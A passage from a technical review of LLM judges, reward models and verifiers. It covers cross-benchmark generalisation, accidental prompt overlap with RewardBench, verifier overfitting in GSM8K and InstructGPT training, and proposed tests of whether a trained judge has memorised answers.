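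The same paper includes a small-scale case similar to GPT-judge. Kim and colleagues trained another Llama-2 judge on the Flask Eval data, using only 12 broad rubrics. It had a higher correlation than Prometheus on Flask Eval (0.517 against 0.467) but a much lower one on Vicuna Bench (0.307 against 0.466). They conclude that training directly on the evaluation data may be the best way to get a judge for one particular task.

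### Four judges on each other's tests

The most cited evidence that fine-tuned judges generalise badly comes from *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* by Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024). They ran each of four released judges on the others' test sets. The first three results columns give the percentage of correct verdicts, and the last gives the correlation with the labels on the seen-rubric half of Prometheus's test. Bold marks a judge's own test.

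| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | **82.4** | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | **69.0** | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | **53.6** | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B, choosing between two | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | |
| Prometheus-13B, marking each response | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | **0.864** |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

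Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned judges are comparable with GPT-4 on their own test sets and fall behind it on others. The first claim is slightly overstated. JudgeLM and Auto-J come within 2 to 3 points of GPT-4 on their own tests, but PandaLM is 7 points behind on its own, where Auto-J also beats it. Every judge in the table does fall behind GPT-4 on other tests. The ranking of the judges also depends on the test, as JudgeLM leads PandaLM by 16 points on JudgeLM's test but trails it slightly on PandaLM's.

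This advantage can't be attributed to familiar questions, because the test sets also differ in almost every other way.

| Judge | Source of questions | What the judge does | Training labels | Test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | Public instruction collections | Scores two responses together | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| PandaLM | Alpaca, a public instruction collection | Picks the better of two | GPT-3.5 | People |
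| Auto-J | Records of human preferences | Picks the better of two or marks one | People | People |
| Prometheus | Written by GPT-4 | Marks one response | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |

Prometheus was right 24.6% of the time when asked to choose between two responses from JudgeLM's test. When Huang and colleagues instead had it score each response separately and compared the scores, it was right 54.2% of the time on the same questions, responses and labels. Changing the format raised its accuracy by about 30 points, three times the largest gap between seen and new questions in the main experiment of Singh and colleagues.

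PandaLM did badly on JudgeLM's test, but it may have trained on some of the test's questions. PandaLM trained on Alpaca, and JudgeLM drew some of its questions from Alpaca-GPT4, a collection that reuses Alpaca's questions with new answers by GPT-4.

The same judge's score on the same test can depend on who measures it. PandaLM-7B gets 69.0% on its own test here but 59.3% in the table from Zhu and colleagues, who took the figure from PandaLM's developers. Differences in prompts or in how ties were treated might explain this, but a nearly 10-point gap makes it risky to compare a "seen" score from one paper with an "unseen" score from another.

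Huang and colleagues also argue that a fine-tuned judge is a "task-specific classifier" that has overfitted its training data. Their best evidence is a judge they built from DeBERTa, a language model that is about one-twentieth the size of JudgeLM-7B and cannot write explanations. Trained on the same data, it scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, only a point below the released JudgeLM. Its verdicts also matched those of larger judges trained on that data much more closely than they matched GPT-4's. Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025) kept the argument in the conference version of the paper, which has the same title.

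JudgeLM's test questions were held out of training, so a classifier that gets 81% of them right has learned something that works on new questions. It seems to have overfitted to a type of question, response and label, rather than to particular questions, and may rely on surface features that happen to predict GPT-4's preferences. The LLMBar test includes four sets of pairs in which the worse response looks more polished. JudgeLM-7B scored between 23% and 47% on these sets, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77% and guessing would score 50%. A judge with this weakness could have a question gap of zero and still be unreliable.

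### Accidental overlap with RewardBench

The judges above had test sets that their developers built alongside the training data. Reward models are usually compared on a shared benchmark, and no one is responsible for keeping its prompts out of their training data. *RewardBench* (2024) pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response, and its developers intended it to include queries unlike the training data. But many of its prompts come from existing sources. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) counts 2,985 prompts in the benchmark and lists MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and LLMBar among the sources, all three of which were already public.

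*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes two reward models trained on about 80,000 preference pairs. The larger one took first place on the RewardBench leaderboard. The RewardBench team then told the researchers that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark.

Nobody seems to have copied the prompts on purpose. They came from Magpie Ultra, a collection built by giving the model Llama-3.1-405B only the text that marks the start of a user's turn and having it generate the question. The RewardBench team suspects that Llama had trained on the benchmark's prompts and reproduced them, though this is unconfirmed. If so, a prompt can pass from a benchmark into a language model's training data, then into that model's output, and then into a judge's training data.

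Liu and colleagues measured the overlap with a script from the RewardBench team, which looks for runs of 7 to 13 words shared by a training prompt and a test prompt. They removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and released the result as version 0.2. They also checked two other popular datasets.

| Training data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
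| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, version 0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, version 0.2 | 460 | 445 |

The cleaning removed 92% of the training prompts that matched RewardBench prompts, but about 15% of RewardBench's prompts still have a match in version 0.2, down from 23%. Liu and colleagues describe the remaining matches as scattered and probably harmless.

Liu and colleagues then retrained both models on the cleaned data. The smaller model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger one's from 93.8 to 94.3, whereas both should have fallen if familiar prompts had inflated them. Removing every pair with a match, including those outside Magpie Ultra, gave nearly identical results. They suggest that the removed pairs may have expressed different preferences from RewardBench's. Another reward model had chosen the better response in each of those pairs, so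 a pair could share a prompt with RewardBench and still train the model to prefer the response that RewardBench marks as worse.

This is evidence against a large effect, but an effect the size of the gaps that Singh and colleagues found could easily go undetected. Cleaning removed all the matches for 213 RewardBench prompts, about 7% of the total. If training on a prompt raised accuracy by 5 points, cleaning would lower the overall score by only about 0.4 points. Even removing the matches for every prompt would lower it by about 1.1 points, and the benefit of dropping badly labelled pairs could hide a drop of that size. A better test would compare scores on the matched and unmatched prompts before and after cleaning, but the paper gives only totals for RewardBench and its four categories.

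The search for shared runs of seven words can also miss related questions and match unrelated ones. The script would treat "How many positive divisors does 72 have?" and the same question about 96 as unrelated, because changing the number breaks the only seven-word run. It would also miss paraphrases and translations, and it could never match a prompt shorter than seven words. It could wrongly match two different questions that share a stock seven-word opening. Comparing embeddings would catch more paraphrases, but applying either method to the preference data doesn't show whether the prompts were in the backbone's pretraining data.

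Developers can also fit a benchmark without training on any of its prompts, by trying many versions of the training data and keeping the one that scores best. After further filtering, Liu and colleagues trained a version of the larger model that scored 96.8, but did not release it. They wrote that it was unclear whether such scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when used to train a language model. Overfitting could explain this, but so could a benchmark that measures the wrong things.

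### A second benchmark with new prompts

The most direct remedy is to write new questions. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses new prompts from people instead of prompts from other evaluations. Reward models score an average of about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

Contamination of the older benchmark may not explain all of the 20-point drop, because the task also changed. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes the new benchmark's 1,865 cases, most of which contain one good response and three bad ones. Guessing scores 25% on these cases, compared with 50% on the original benchmark. A reward model that ranks the good response above any given bad one 90% of the time would score 90% on pairs. If its three comparisons were independent, it would put the good response first in 0.9³, or 73%, of the four-response cases. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because all three comparisons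 involve the same good response. The change from two responses to four could therefore account for a large part of a 20-point drop. The new benchmark's developers also set out to make it harder.

Measuring how new prompts affect scores on both benchmarks would require old and new prompts with the same format, the same number of responses and similar difficulty. It would also require scores from models whose training data can be inspected.

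Prompts that are new when a benchmark is released may not be new to later judges. *Beyond Rubrics* uses 500 RewardBench 2 cases to develop written instructions for judges and tests the instructions on another 1,263. This split is sound because each case has its own prompt, but if a later judge trains on all the public cases, none of them can test it on new questions. Anyone reading a RewardBench 2 score in 2026 therefore needs to know whether and how the judge's developers used the benchmark after June 2025.

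### What to check before trusting a score

A user who wants to know how a judge will do on new questions should look for the following in its documentation.

- **The split.** The developers should state that no test *question* occurs in training, not just that no records are identical.
- **The search for near-duplicates.** The developers should report how many test questions still have a match. The Skywork data would look almost clean if one counted only the training prompts.
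- **Other models on the same test.** Besides the backbone's score, it helps to have the score of a model trained on neither dataset when a judge does worse on a second test. The second test may simply be harder, as GPT-3.5's scores suggest PandaLM's is.
- **Labels and format.** If GPT-4 labelled both the training and the test data, a high score means that the judge agrees with GPT-4, which may not be what the user wants. A judge trained to mark single responses needs a test in that format.
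- **How often the developers looked.** A test set that they used to choose the training data or settings will give too high a score, even if all of its questions are new to the judge.

The published scores are not enough to calculate the gap between seen and unseen questions for any judge in this section. GPT-judge has published scores only for seen questions, and JudgeLM and Prometheus have them only for unseen ones.

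## Verifiers trained on few problems or for many passes

Developers can look for a question gap while a judge is still training. At intervals, they test it on new responses to its training problems and on responses to held-out problems, then plot both accuracies. If both rise, the judge is learning something that also applies to new problems. If accuracy keeps rising on the training problems but levels off on the new ones, what the judge is still learning applies only to those training problems. If accuracy on new problems falls, further training is reducing the judge's ability to generalize.

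From the second pass onwards, the training loss is a poor substitute for the first curve, because it measures error on responses the judge has already trained on. But in a single pass over many responses per problem, each response is new to the judge and the problem is usually familiar. The error just before each update then measures how well the judge grades new responses to seen problems. Developers could compare it with the error on held-out problems with almost no extra computation.

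### One hundred solutions to each problem

Cobbe and colleagues first suggested that a verifier might learn its training problems instead of learning to check solutions. They built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve, and kept 1,000 for testing. They told the problem writers not to reuse templates and used similarity scores to catch those who did, so few test problems should be close copies of training problems.

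They trained a verifier in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a generator for two passes over the training problems and their reference solutions.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one by whether its final answer is right.
3. Train the verifier for one pass over the labelled solutions.

For each test problem, the generator then wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose the one it scored highest. With all 7,500 training problems, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier solved slightly more test problems than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer. With small training sets, adding a verifier did not improve on fine-tuning alone. The 175-billion-parameter verifiers needed fewer training problems than the 6-billion-parameter ones before they began to help.

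Cobbe and colleagues believe that verifiers trained on small sets overfit to the correct answers, and that this "happens faster than learning more generalizable properties of correct reasoning". A verifier that has memorized the answer to a training problem can match the training labels on all 100 solutions to it, even those that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, which a careful checker would mark wrong. A training set of 500 problems has only 500 answers to memorize, and the verifier can use each one 100 times in a single pass. A set of 7,500 problems has 15 times as many answers, while one good method of checking works for all of them.

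But the researchers didn't test this explanation directly, and a small training set has other disadvantages. At 100 solutions per problem, 500 problems give 50,000 labelled solutions, compared with 750,000 from 7,500 problems, so the verifier gets far less training. A smaller set also has less variety. It may contain hardly any problems about percentages, so even a verifier that checks every step could do badly on a new one. Memorization and a lack of variety would both produce good results on training problems and poor results on new ones. The published curves also show only the share of test problems solved, with no matching score on training problems.

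### Changes that reduced overfitting

Cobbe and colleagues' other experiments are more informative because they changed how the verifier learned without changing the problems. One version scored each solution once, after reading all of it, and another gave a score after every token (a word or piece of a word). The single-score verifier soon showed signs of overfitting. The token-by-token verifier learned more slowly at first, but it was still improving late in training and ended up performing better.

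The researchers suggest that scoring every token pushes the verifier to assess the reasoning throughout a solution instead of memorizing the final answer. This makes sense, since a memorized answer helps little in scoring a solution that hasn't reached its answer yet.

They also tried dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training and so makes details harder to memorize. Dropout at 20% raised the single-score verifier to about the level of the token-by-token one, which gained only slightly from dropout. Every version was trained on the same problems, so greater variety can't explain these improvements. But dropout discourages all kinds of memorizing, so the single-score verifier may have been memorizing the wording of solutions as well as their answers.

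The verifier was trained to write the reference solutions as well as to grade solutions, in equal proportion. Each problem had 100 graded solutions and one reference solution, so the verifier trained on each reference solution about 100 times in its single pass. That repetition should have made the correct answers very easy to memorize, yet the extra training improved results on new problems. At least with 7,500 training problems, memorizing the answers doesn't seem to stop a verifier from learning to grade answers to new problems.

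A verifier may succeed on new problems without checking every step. A small verifier paired with a large generator did much better than a large verifier paired with a small generator. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse heuristics.

### Comparisons that share a prompt

OpenAI ran into similar overfitting with the reward model for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how people ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and each response occurs in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They point out that one pass can update the model eight times on the same response, much as eight passes would.

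Their solution was to process all the pairs from one prompt together and average the loss:

loss for one prompt = −(1 ÷ number of pairs) × the sum over pairs of log σ(score of better response − score of worse response)

Apart from the averaging, this is the usual Bradley–Terry training of a reward model, where σ is the logistic function. The model now gets one combined update from each prompt and reads each response once. The paper reports much better accuracy and loss on validation data. The researchers split their data by user, so the validation prompts came from people with no prompts in the training set. This is often stricter than a grouped split, although two users could still have sent the same prompt.

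Averaging also changes how much each prompt counts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that without averaging, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss. Nine responses make 36 pairs and four make only six, so a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four. Some of the improvement may have come from this reweighting.

It's also unclear whether the reward model overfitted to the prompts or to the responses, since both were repeated. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifiers on each problem 100 times, with mostly different solutions, and the token-by-token version kept improving. Repeating a prompt may therefore do less harm when the responses are new, although the two tasks differ too much for a firm comparison.

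### How many passes are too many

More passes don't change the variety of problems, so if accuracy on new problems falls as the passes continue, a narrow choice of problems can't explain the fall. In Singh and colleagues' updating experiment, for example, one more pass over the same problems with new solutions helped two of the three judges mainly on seen questions.

The InstructGPT researchers trained their reward model for one pass because further passes quickly overfitted it and clearly worsened its validation loss. But loss can worsen without the model giving more wrong verdicts. A judge that is right 80% of the time and gives each verdict 80% confidence has an average log loss of 0.50. If further training raises its confidence to 99% without changing any verdict, its loss rises to 0.93.

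The same paper found this in models that write responses. Their validation loss began to worsen after one pass, but further passes, up to 16 in total, improved both their reward-model scores and people's ratings of their responses. So a developer who wants a judge to grade new questions well should plot both accuracy and loss on such questions.

Other researchers have used many more passes. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) describes reward models trained for 30 or 50 passes on feedback from 2,835 examples. The researchers kept the version that did best on a development set, which limits the damage from overfitting because they can discard later versions that do worse.

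The number of passes can also be misleading, because it doesn't show how often a judge meets each problem.

| Training | Records per problem | Passes | Encounters with each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues, graded solutions only | 100 solutions | 1 | 100 |
| InstructGPT, nine responses, shuffled pairs | 36 pairs | 1 | 36 |
| InstructGPT, pairs grouped by prompt | 1 group | 1 | 1 |
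| Singh and colleagues, mathematics | at least 1.75 pairs on average | 3 | at least 5 on average |

By this count, Singh and colleagues' mathematics judges had far less repetition in training than a GSM8K verifier trained for one pass, but they still had a question gap.

### More questions or more responses

Suppose a developer can collect 10,000 labelled responses. They could cover 1,000 problems with 10 responses each, or 100 problems with 100 each. To grade the responses from memory, a verifier would have to memorize 1,000 answers in the first case but only 100 in the second.

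A developer who chose the set with more pairs of right and wrong responses would pick the second, which is easier to memorize. If half the responses to each problem are right, 10 responses make 5 × 5 = 25 pairs and 100 make 50 × 50 = 2,500. The first set's 1,000 problems then yield 25,000 pairs, and the second set's 100 problems yield 250,000.

Using only one response per problem also has a drawback, because the verifier could then grade based on how hard the problem looks instead of what the solution says. The best number of responses per problem may therefore be more than one but well below 100.

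The limit on training data depends on who labels the responses. When a program compares final answers with an answer key, labelling extra responses takes little effort, but new problems with known answers are scarce. Labelling each response takes much more work when people mark every step.

*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) compares training search models on more queries with training them on more relevant passages per query. These models score a passage's relevance to a query much as a reward model scores a response to a prompt. The researchers kept the number of positive labels fixed by using all the queries with one relevant passage each, half the queries with two, a third with three, or a quarter with four. The more passages each query had, the worse the model ranked its top results. The researchers recommend covering more queries when labels are expensive.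 However, they also trained for more passes on the sets with fewer queries, up to five instead of three, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of having fewer queries.

Models that learn to solve problems gave a different result. The 2026 paper *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* reports training four base models on sets ranging from 500 problems with 128 sampled solutions each to 16,000 problems with four each, or about 64,000 solutions either way. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks barely changed for any of them. So 500 problems can be varied enough to teach a model something that works on new ones. This makes lack of variety a slightly less convincing explanation for why verifiers trained on small sets fail. But a model learning to solve problems has whole solutions to imitate, whereas a verifier may get only a right-or-wrong label,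 which it can predict from a memorized answer.

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) compares training sets for process reward models, which are verifiers that score each step of a solution. One set had one solution to each of 100,000 problems from NuminaMath, a large mathematics collection. Another, PRM800K, has human-labeled steps for many solutions to far fewer problems. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, the model trained on the NuminaMath problems had an F1 of 0.673, while the model trained on PRM800K had 0.575. The paper concludes that the diversity of problems matters more than the number of step labels.

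That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. The two sets drew their problems from different collections, and a language model, QwQ-32B, labelled the first set while people labelled the second. QwQ-32B scores 0.816 on ProcessBench, so its labels may have suited this test. The paper's text describes PRM800K as 369,000 samples from 12,000 problems, but its table lists 460,000 solutions to 7,500 problems. A better test would take both sets from NuminaMath, use the same labeller, and compare 100,000 problems with one solution each to 10,000 problems with ten.

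The same researchers matched the 0.673 result with half the labels. They had a partly trained verifier score each solution, then sent only the solutions whose scores were uncertain for labelling.

The source of the responses can also matter. *V-STaR* compares 48 solutions per problem from one round of sampling with 16 from each of three rounds, where the generator improves between rounds. The three-round version did better on new problems, but its final generator was also better, so the improvement didn't come from the verifier alone.

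### What recent verifiers hold out

PRM800K uses an unusual split of MATH, a collection of competition problems that originally had 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. In 2023, OpenAI researchers moved 4,500 of the test problems into training and tested on the remaining 500, now known as MATH500. A verifier trained on the full PRM800K problem set has therefore seen 90% of the original MATH test set, so its score on all 5,000 problems would be a poor measure of how well it grades answers to new questions.

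*Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes a verifier trained on problems from the original MATH training set and from AIME competitions between 1983 and 2023. When it chose among 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem, 81.6% of its choices were right, compared with 77.8% for the next-best verifier. On AIME 2024 it tied with an older verifier at 26.7%, or eight of 30 problems. One more correct choice would have added 3.3 points, so AIME alone is too small a test.

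Verifiers of written proofs are a slightly different case, because a proof often has no final answer to remember. *LeanPRM* (2026) tests such verifiers on 200 held-out theorems, half with a correct proof and half with an incorrect one. Each verifier in the main comparison received the same amount of training, 500 updates or enough for 32,000 proofs, but the amount of repetition differed. Those updates made 3.12 passes over the paper's own training set of 10,264 proofs, but only 0.45 over the 70,502 solutions taken from PRM800K. If the PRM800K solutions cover about 12,000 problems, the verifier trained on them was still trained on the average problem between two and three times.

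Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, screened for near-duplicates more carefully. They embedded all their mathematics problems and removed any test problem whose similarity to a training problem exceeded 0.8 (1 means identical). This left about 150 problems in each of two groups. The generator, Qwen3-8B, had solved the "Hard" problems in fewer than 20% of its attempts and the "Hardest" problems in none of its 32 attempts.

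Their verifier accepts or rejects a solution and explains what is wrong with it. The generator then tries again, for up to 20 rounds. To train the verifier, the researchers showed a copy of the same model the reference solution and had it criticize the generator's attempts. The verifier learned to give similar criticism without seeing the reference. The researchers also rewarded it for correct verdicts.

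This method could encourage memorizing, because the verifier could imitate the better-informed copy either by learning to find mistakes or by remembering the reference solutions to its training problems. Only learning to find mistakes would help on new problems, and the trained verifier did help. On the Hard problems, the generator reached 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On the Hardest problems it reached 5.5%, about double its result with the untrained verifier. On science problems, training the verifier raised the score from 11.4% to 42.4% on the Hard ones and from 2.1% to 21.0% on the Hardest.

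Training on the verdict reward alone helped only marginally in mathematics. This may be because that reward is the easiest to earn by recalling answers, but it could equally be because the reward contains no information about where a solution went wrong.

These scores measure how often the generator ends up with the right answer, so they depend on the verifier's advice as well as its verdicts. When Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verdicts with the true labels, the trained verifier's advice still raised accuracy on Hard problems by 3.2 points more than the untrained verifier's. Training also improved the verdicts. When the two verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those accepted by the trained one were three to five times as likely to be correct.

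The main results don't include the verifier's score on the training problems, so we can't tell whether it does better on those than on new ones. Testing this would only require using the existing verifier to grade new attempts at the training problems.

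## Tests of whether a judge remembers the answer

Grading new attempts at Wu and Raghunathan's training problems would show whether their verifier has a question gap, but not what caused it. A judge that has memorized answers can have the same gap as one that has learned some useful mathematics.

### What could produce a gap

The simplest explanation is answer recall, such as remembering "12" for the divisor problem.

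A judge could also have memorized the usual wrong answer. Generators that don't add one to each exponent will keep getting 6, so new wrong responses often end in a number that was rejected in training. Rejecting the 6 gives the same verdict as recognizing the 12, but it only works while generators keep making the same mistake. Wrong answers are easier to memorize for multiple-choice questions, which have only a few wrong options.

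A verifier that grades single solutions could instead learn how hard each training question is and reject most solutions to the hard ones. This estimate cancels out in a pairwise judge, because both solutions answer the same question.

A fourth possibility is that the judge has learned about the topic. Training on the divisor problem may teach a judge to add one to each exponent, which would help it grade any question about divisors. This knowledge produces a gap only when the new questions need facts or methods that the training questions didn't cover, such as a theorem that only one problem in the collection uses.

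Finally, the new questions may be harder. The backbone's scores show no sign of this for the largest gap that Singh and colleagues found, and a difficulty estimate can't explain that gap either, because the judge compared pairs of answers. The remaining explanations for the gap are recall of right answers, recognition of wrong ones, and knowledge.

### How training could store an answer

Singh and colleagues' judges never received the answer key, but the GPT-4o explanations in their training data probably contained many of the answers. When GPT-4o correctly chooses Response A, its explanation will often state the result, for instance that 72 has 12 divisors. SFT then trains the judge to write that sentence after reading the question. DPO trains it to prefer that explanation to one that may defend the wrong answer, 6.

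A judge trained only on verdicts, without explanations, could also memorize answers. If the answer to a question is 12, the response pairs for that question differ in wording, but the response ending in 12 is always labeled the better one.

### How much recall would be enough

A simple model shows how much recall it would take to produce a given gap. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy on unseen questions and *k* the share of seen questions whose answers it recalls. Suppose that recall always gives the right verdict and that the judge is no more likely to recall easy questions than hard ones. It then gets all of the recalled questions right and a share *a* of the rest:

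seen accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*

Solving for *k* gives

*k* = (seen accuracy − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*)

The judge with the largest gap, Mistral-24B with SFT+DPO on strong mathematics responses, scored 81.31% on seen questions and 71.14% on unseen ones. So *k* is 10.17 ÷ 28.86, or about 35%. Recalling the answers to about a third of its training questions would be enough to produce the whole gap, but this calculation doesn't show that the judge recalled any of them.

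The figure depends heavily on the two assumptions. If recalling the answer led to the right verdict only 90% of the time, the judge would have to recall 54% of the answers. If it recalled answers only for questions it would otherwise have judged wrongly, about 10% would be enough. If it recalled answers only for questions it would have judged correctly anyway, it could remember most of its training set and show no gap at all, so a small gap doesn't rule out memorization.

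The model's estimates are also hard to reconcile with the idea that judges store answers by copying the teacher's explanations. For the same backbone and responses, *k* is 31% after DPO but less than 5% after SFT, although SFT trains the judge directly on the good explanations. The SFT judge may have stored few answers, or it may have stored them without learning to use them in its verdicts. *k* is also only 11% for Mistral-24B with SFT+DPO on strong multiple-choice responses, even though that judge was trained on each question at least ten times.

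### Tests that separate the explanations

Each test below changes the judge's input or task for both seen and unseen questions. The table gives the expected effect on the question gap, except where noted.

| Test | Answer recall | Recognized wrong answer | Difficulty estimate (single solutions only) | Knowledge of method or topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the question | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks | Mostly stays |
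| Hide the reasoning and show only final answers | Stays or grows | Stays or grows | Stays | Shrinks |
| Change the numbers so that the old right answer is wrong | Reverses: accuracy falls below that on new questions | Disappears | Mostly stays | Mostly stays |
| Paraphrase the question | Shrinks if the memory depends on the wording | Shrinks if the memory depends on the wording | Shrinks if the memory depends on the wording | Stays |
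| Ask the judge to solve the questions, before and after training | It solves more of the seen questions afterwards, even without working | No change in solving | No change in solving | It solves more of them if it can write out its working |
| Supply the reference answer | Nearly closes | Nearly closes | Nearly closes | Shrinks but may not close |

The backbone should take every test as well. If the gap comes from harder new questions, the backbone will show it too.

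Changing the numbers in a training question is the most informative test, because answer recall is the only explanation under which the judge should do worse on the changed question than on a new one. Suppose the judge was trained on a question that asks how many divisors 72 has, and the answer is 12. The experimenters change 72 to 144, which is 2⁴ × 3² and so has 5 × 3 = 15 divisors. They then show the judge a correct solution and one that gets 12 by miscounting the twos and factoring 144 as 2³ × 3². A judge that has stored 12 as the answer will prefer the wrong solution.

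If the Mistral-24B judge did recall 35% of the answers and applied them to the altered questions, it would get all of those wrong and 71% of the others right. Its accuracy would be about 46%, 25 points below its score on new questions. With 200 altered questions, the margin of error would be about 7 points, so the drop would be easy to see. The experimenters would also need to give the same pairs to a judge that hadn't trained on the original questions, since wrong solutions built to end in a chosen number may be unusually hard to spot.

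If accuracy didn't fall, the judge could still be recalling answers, but only when the numbers match exactly. Paraphrasing the question while keeping its numbers would help check this. A gap that shrinks after paraphrasing suggests that the judge remembers the wording, but one that persists could come from knowledge or from a more flexible memory.

Hiding the reasoning in the two solutions works best as a test of memory if the judge must give its verdict without reasoning first. If it can reason, a judge built on a strong model can solve the problem itself and compare its result with the two final answers. Hiding the question is less informative because solutions tend to restate it, so that a reader can guess the question from a line such as "72 = 2³ × 3²".

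Experimenters can test whether a judge recognizes wrong answers from training without collecting new verdicts. They could split the existing test pairs on seen questions by whether the wrong answer also appeared in training. If the advantage on seen questions appears only when the wrong answer did, the judge is probably recognizing old mistakes. Common mistakes might also be easier to catch, so experimenters would also need to compare the backbone's scores on the two groups.

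When Singh and colleagues tested judges on answers from unfamiliar generators, the average mathematics gap shrank by 1.5 points, which is some evidence on this point. Different generators may make different mistakes, so the gap could have shrunk because the judges no longer recognized the wrong answers. It could also have shrunk because they didn't know the generators' style. The drop is small enough that sampling error may explain some of it.

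### What knowing the answer is worth to a judge

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran the reference-answer test on prompted models that had not been trained as judges on those questions. Their results show how much a judge gains from having a reference answer, but they can't show that a trained judge recalls answers.

The researchers used 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a public benchmark, and wrote 160 new ones about business and finance. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 responses. Five of the models then acted as judges. Because the judges had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

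The table shows judges' agreement with the human verdicts on pairs of one right and one wrong response, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The three figures in each group are for a judge given no reference answer, its own answer as the reference, and a correct answer written by a person.

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly: none / own / human | Questions it answered incorrectly: none / own / human |
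|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.30 / 0.16 / 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.39 / 0.35 / 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 / 0.88 / 0.91 | −0.08 / −0.08 / 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.69 / 0.78 | 0.21 / 0.14 / 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.02 / 0.56 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on questions it couldn't. If the right response came first in half of the pairs, GPT-4o judged about 89% of pairs correctly when it could answer the question and 65% when it couldn't. With the human reference, it judged 96% and about 92% correctly.

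For four of the five judges, giving the judge the right answer removed most of the difference between the two groups. For Llama 3.3, the difference fell from 0.40 to 0.01. Yi 1.5 was the exception, with a difference of 0.18 before and 0.21 after. Most judges therefore seem to struggle with questions they can't answer mainly because they don't know the answers, not because those questions are harder to grade for other reasons. A trained judge that had stored the answers could gain a lot.

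Even with the human reference, accuracy ranged from about 78% to 96%, so the recall model is wrong to assume that a judge who knows the answer always gives the right verdict. If recall is independent of difficulty, the Mistral-24B judge would therefore probably have to recall more than 35% of the answers.

The columns for the judge's own answer show how judges grade when the answer they remember may be wrong. Showing judges their own answers raised agreement for all five judges on questions they had answered correctly. On questions they had got wrong, it lowered agreement for four judges and made no difference for Phi-4, though several of these drops are within the margin of error. Krumdick and colleagues also gave judges deliberately wrong references, which led them to mark more correct responses as incorrect. References taken from unrelated questions didn't have this effect. Occasionally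 a judge identified the reference as wrong and didn't follow it.

This is close to what the changed-numbers test would measure. A judge that has stored 12 and is given the question about 144 has, in effect, a plausible but wrong reference. The prompted judges usually followed such a reference, but a reference in the prompt may have more influence than a weak memory from training.

### Whether a judge can solve what it can judge

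Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest that judges often produce their own answer and compare the response with it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar link between solving and judging in a larger study of 37 models on nine benchmarks. These were also prompted models without judge training. Models that solved more problems tended to verify more accurately, and verifiers were more accurate on tasks that models solved more often.

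They also compared the solutions that different models wrote. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled those it was grading, the more often it accepted wrong solutions. The verifier may reach the same wrong answer and treat the match as a sign of correctness, or it may favor a familiar style of argument.

Lu and colleagues measure how useful verification is by subtracting the share of all solutions that are correct from the share of *accepted* solutions that are correct. If half of a model's solutions are correct and 70% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 20 percentage points. Gains were larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for questions that depend on facts. A verifier can check a completed Sudoku grid even if it can't solve the puzzle, but it usually needs to know the relevant chemistry to check a claim about chemistry.

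Remembering training questions should therefore matter most for factual questions, where a judge has little else to base its grade on. But Singh and colleagues found a smaller gap on multiple-choice questions than on mathematics. This is some evidence against answer recall as the main cause, although the two experiments aren't closely comparable.

Applying the solving test to a trained judge would need care, because a judge may recognize a right answer that it can't produce. Razin and colleagues showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding one can be very hard, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows an existing link.

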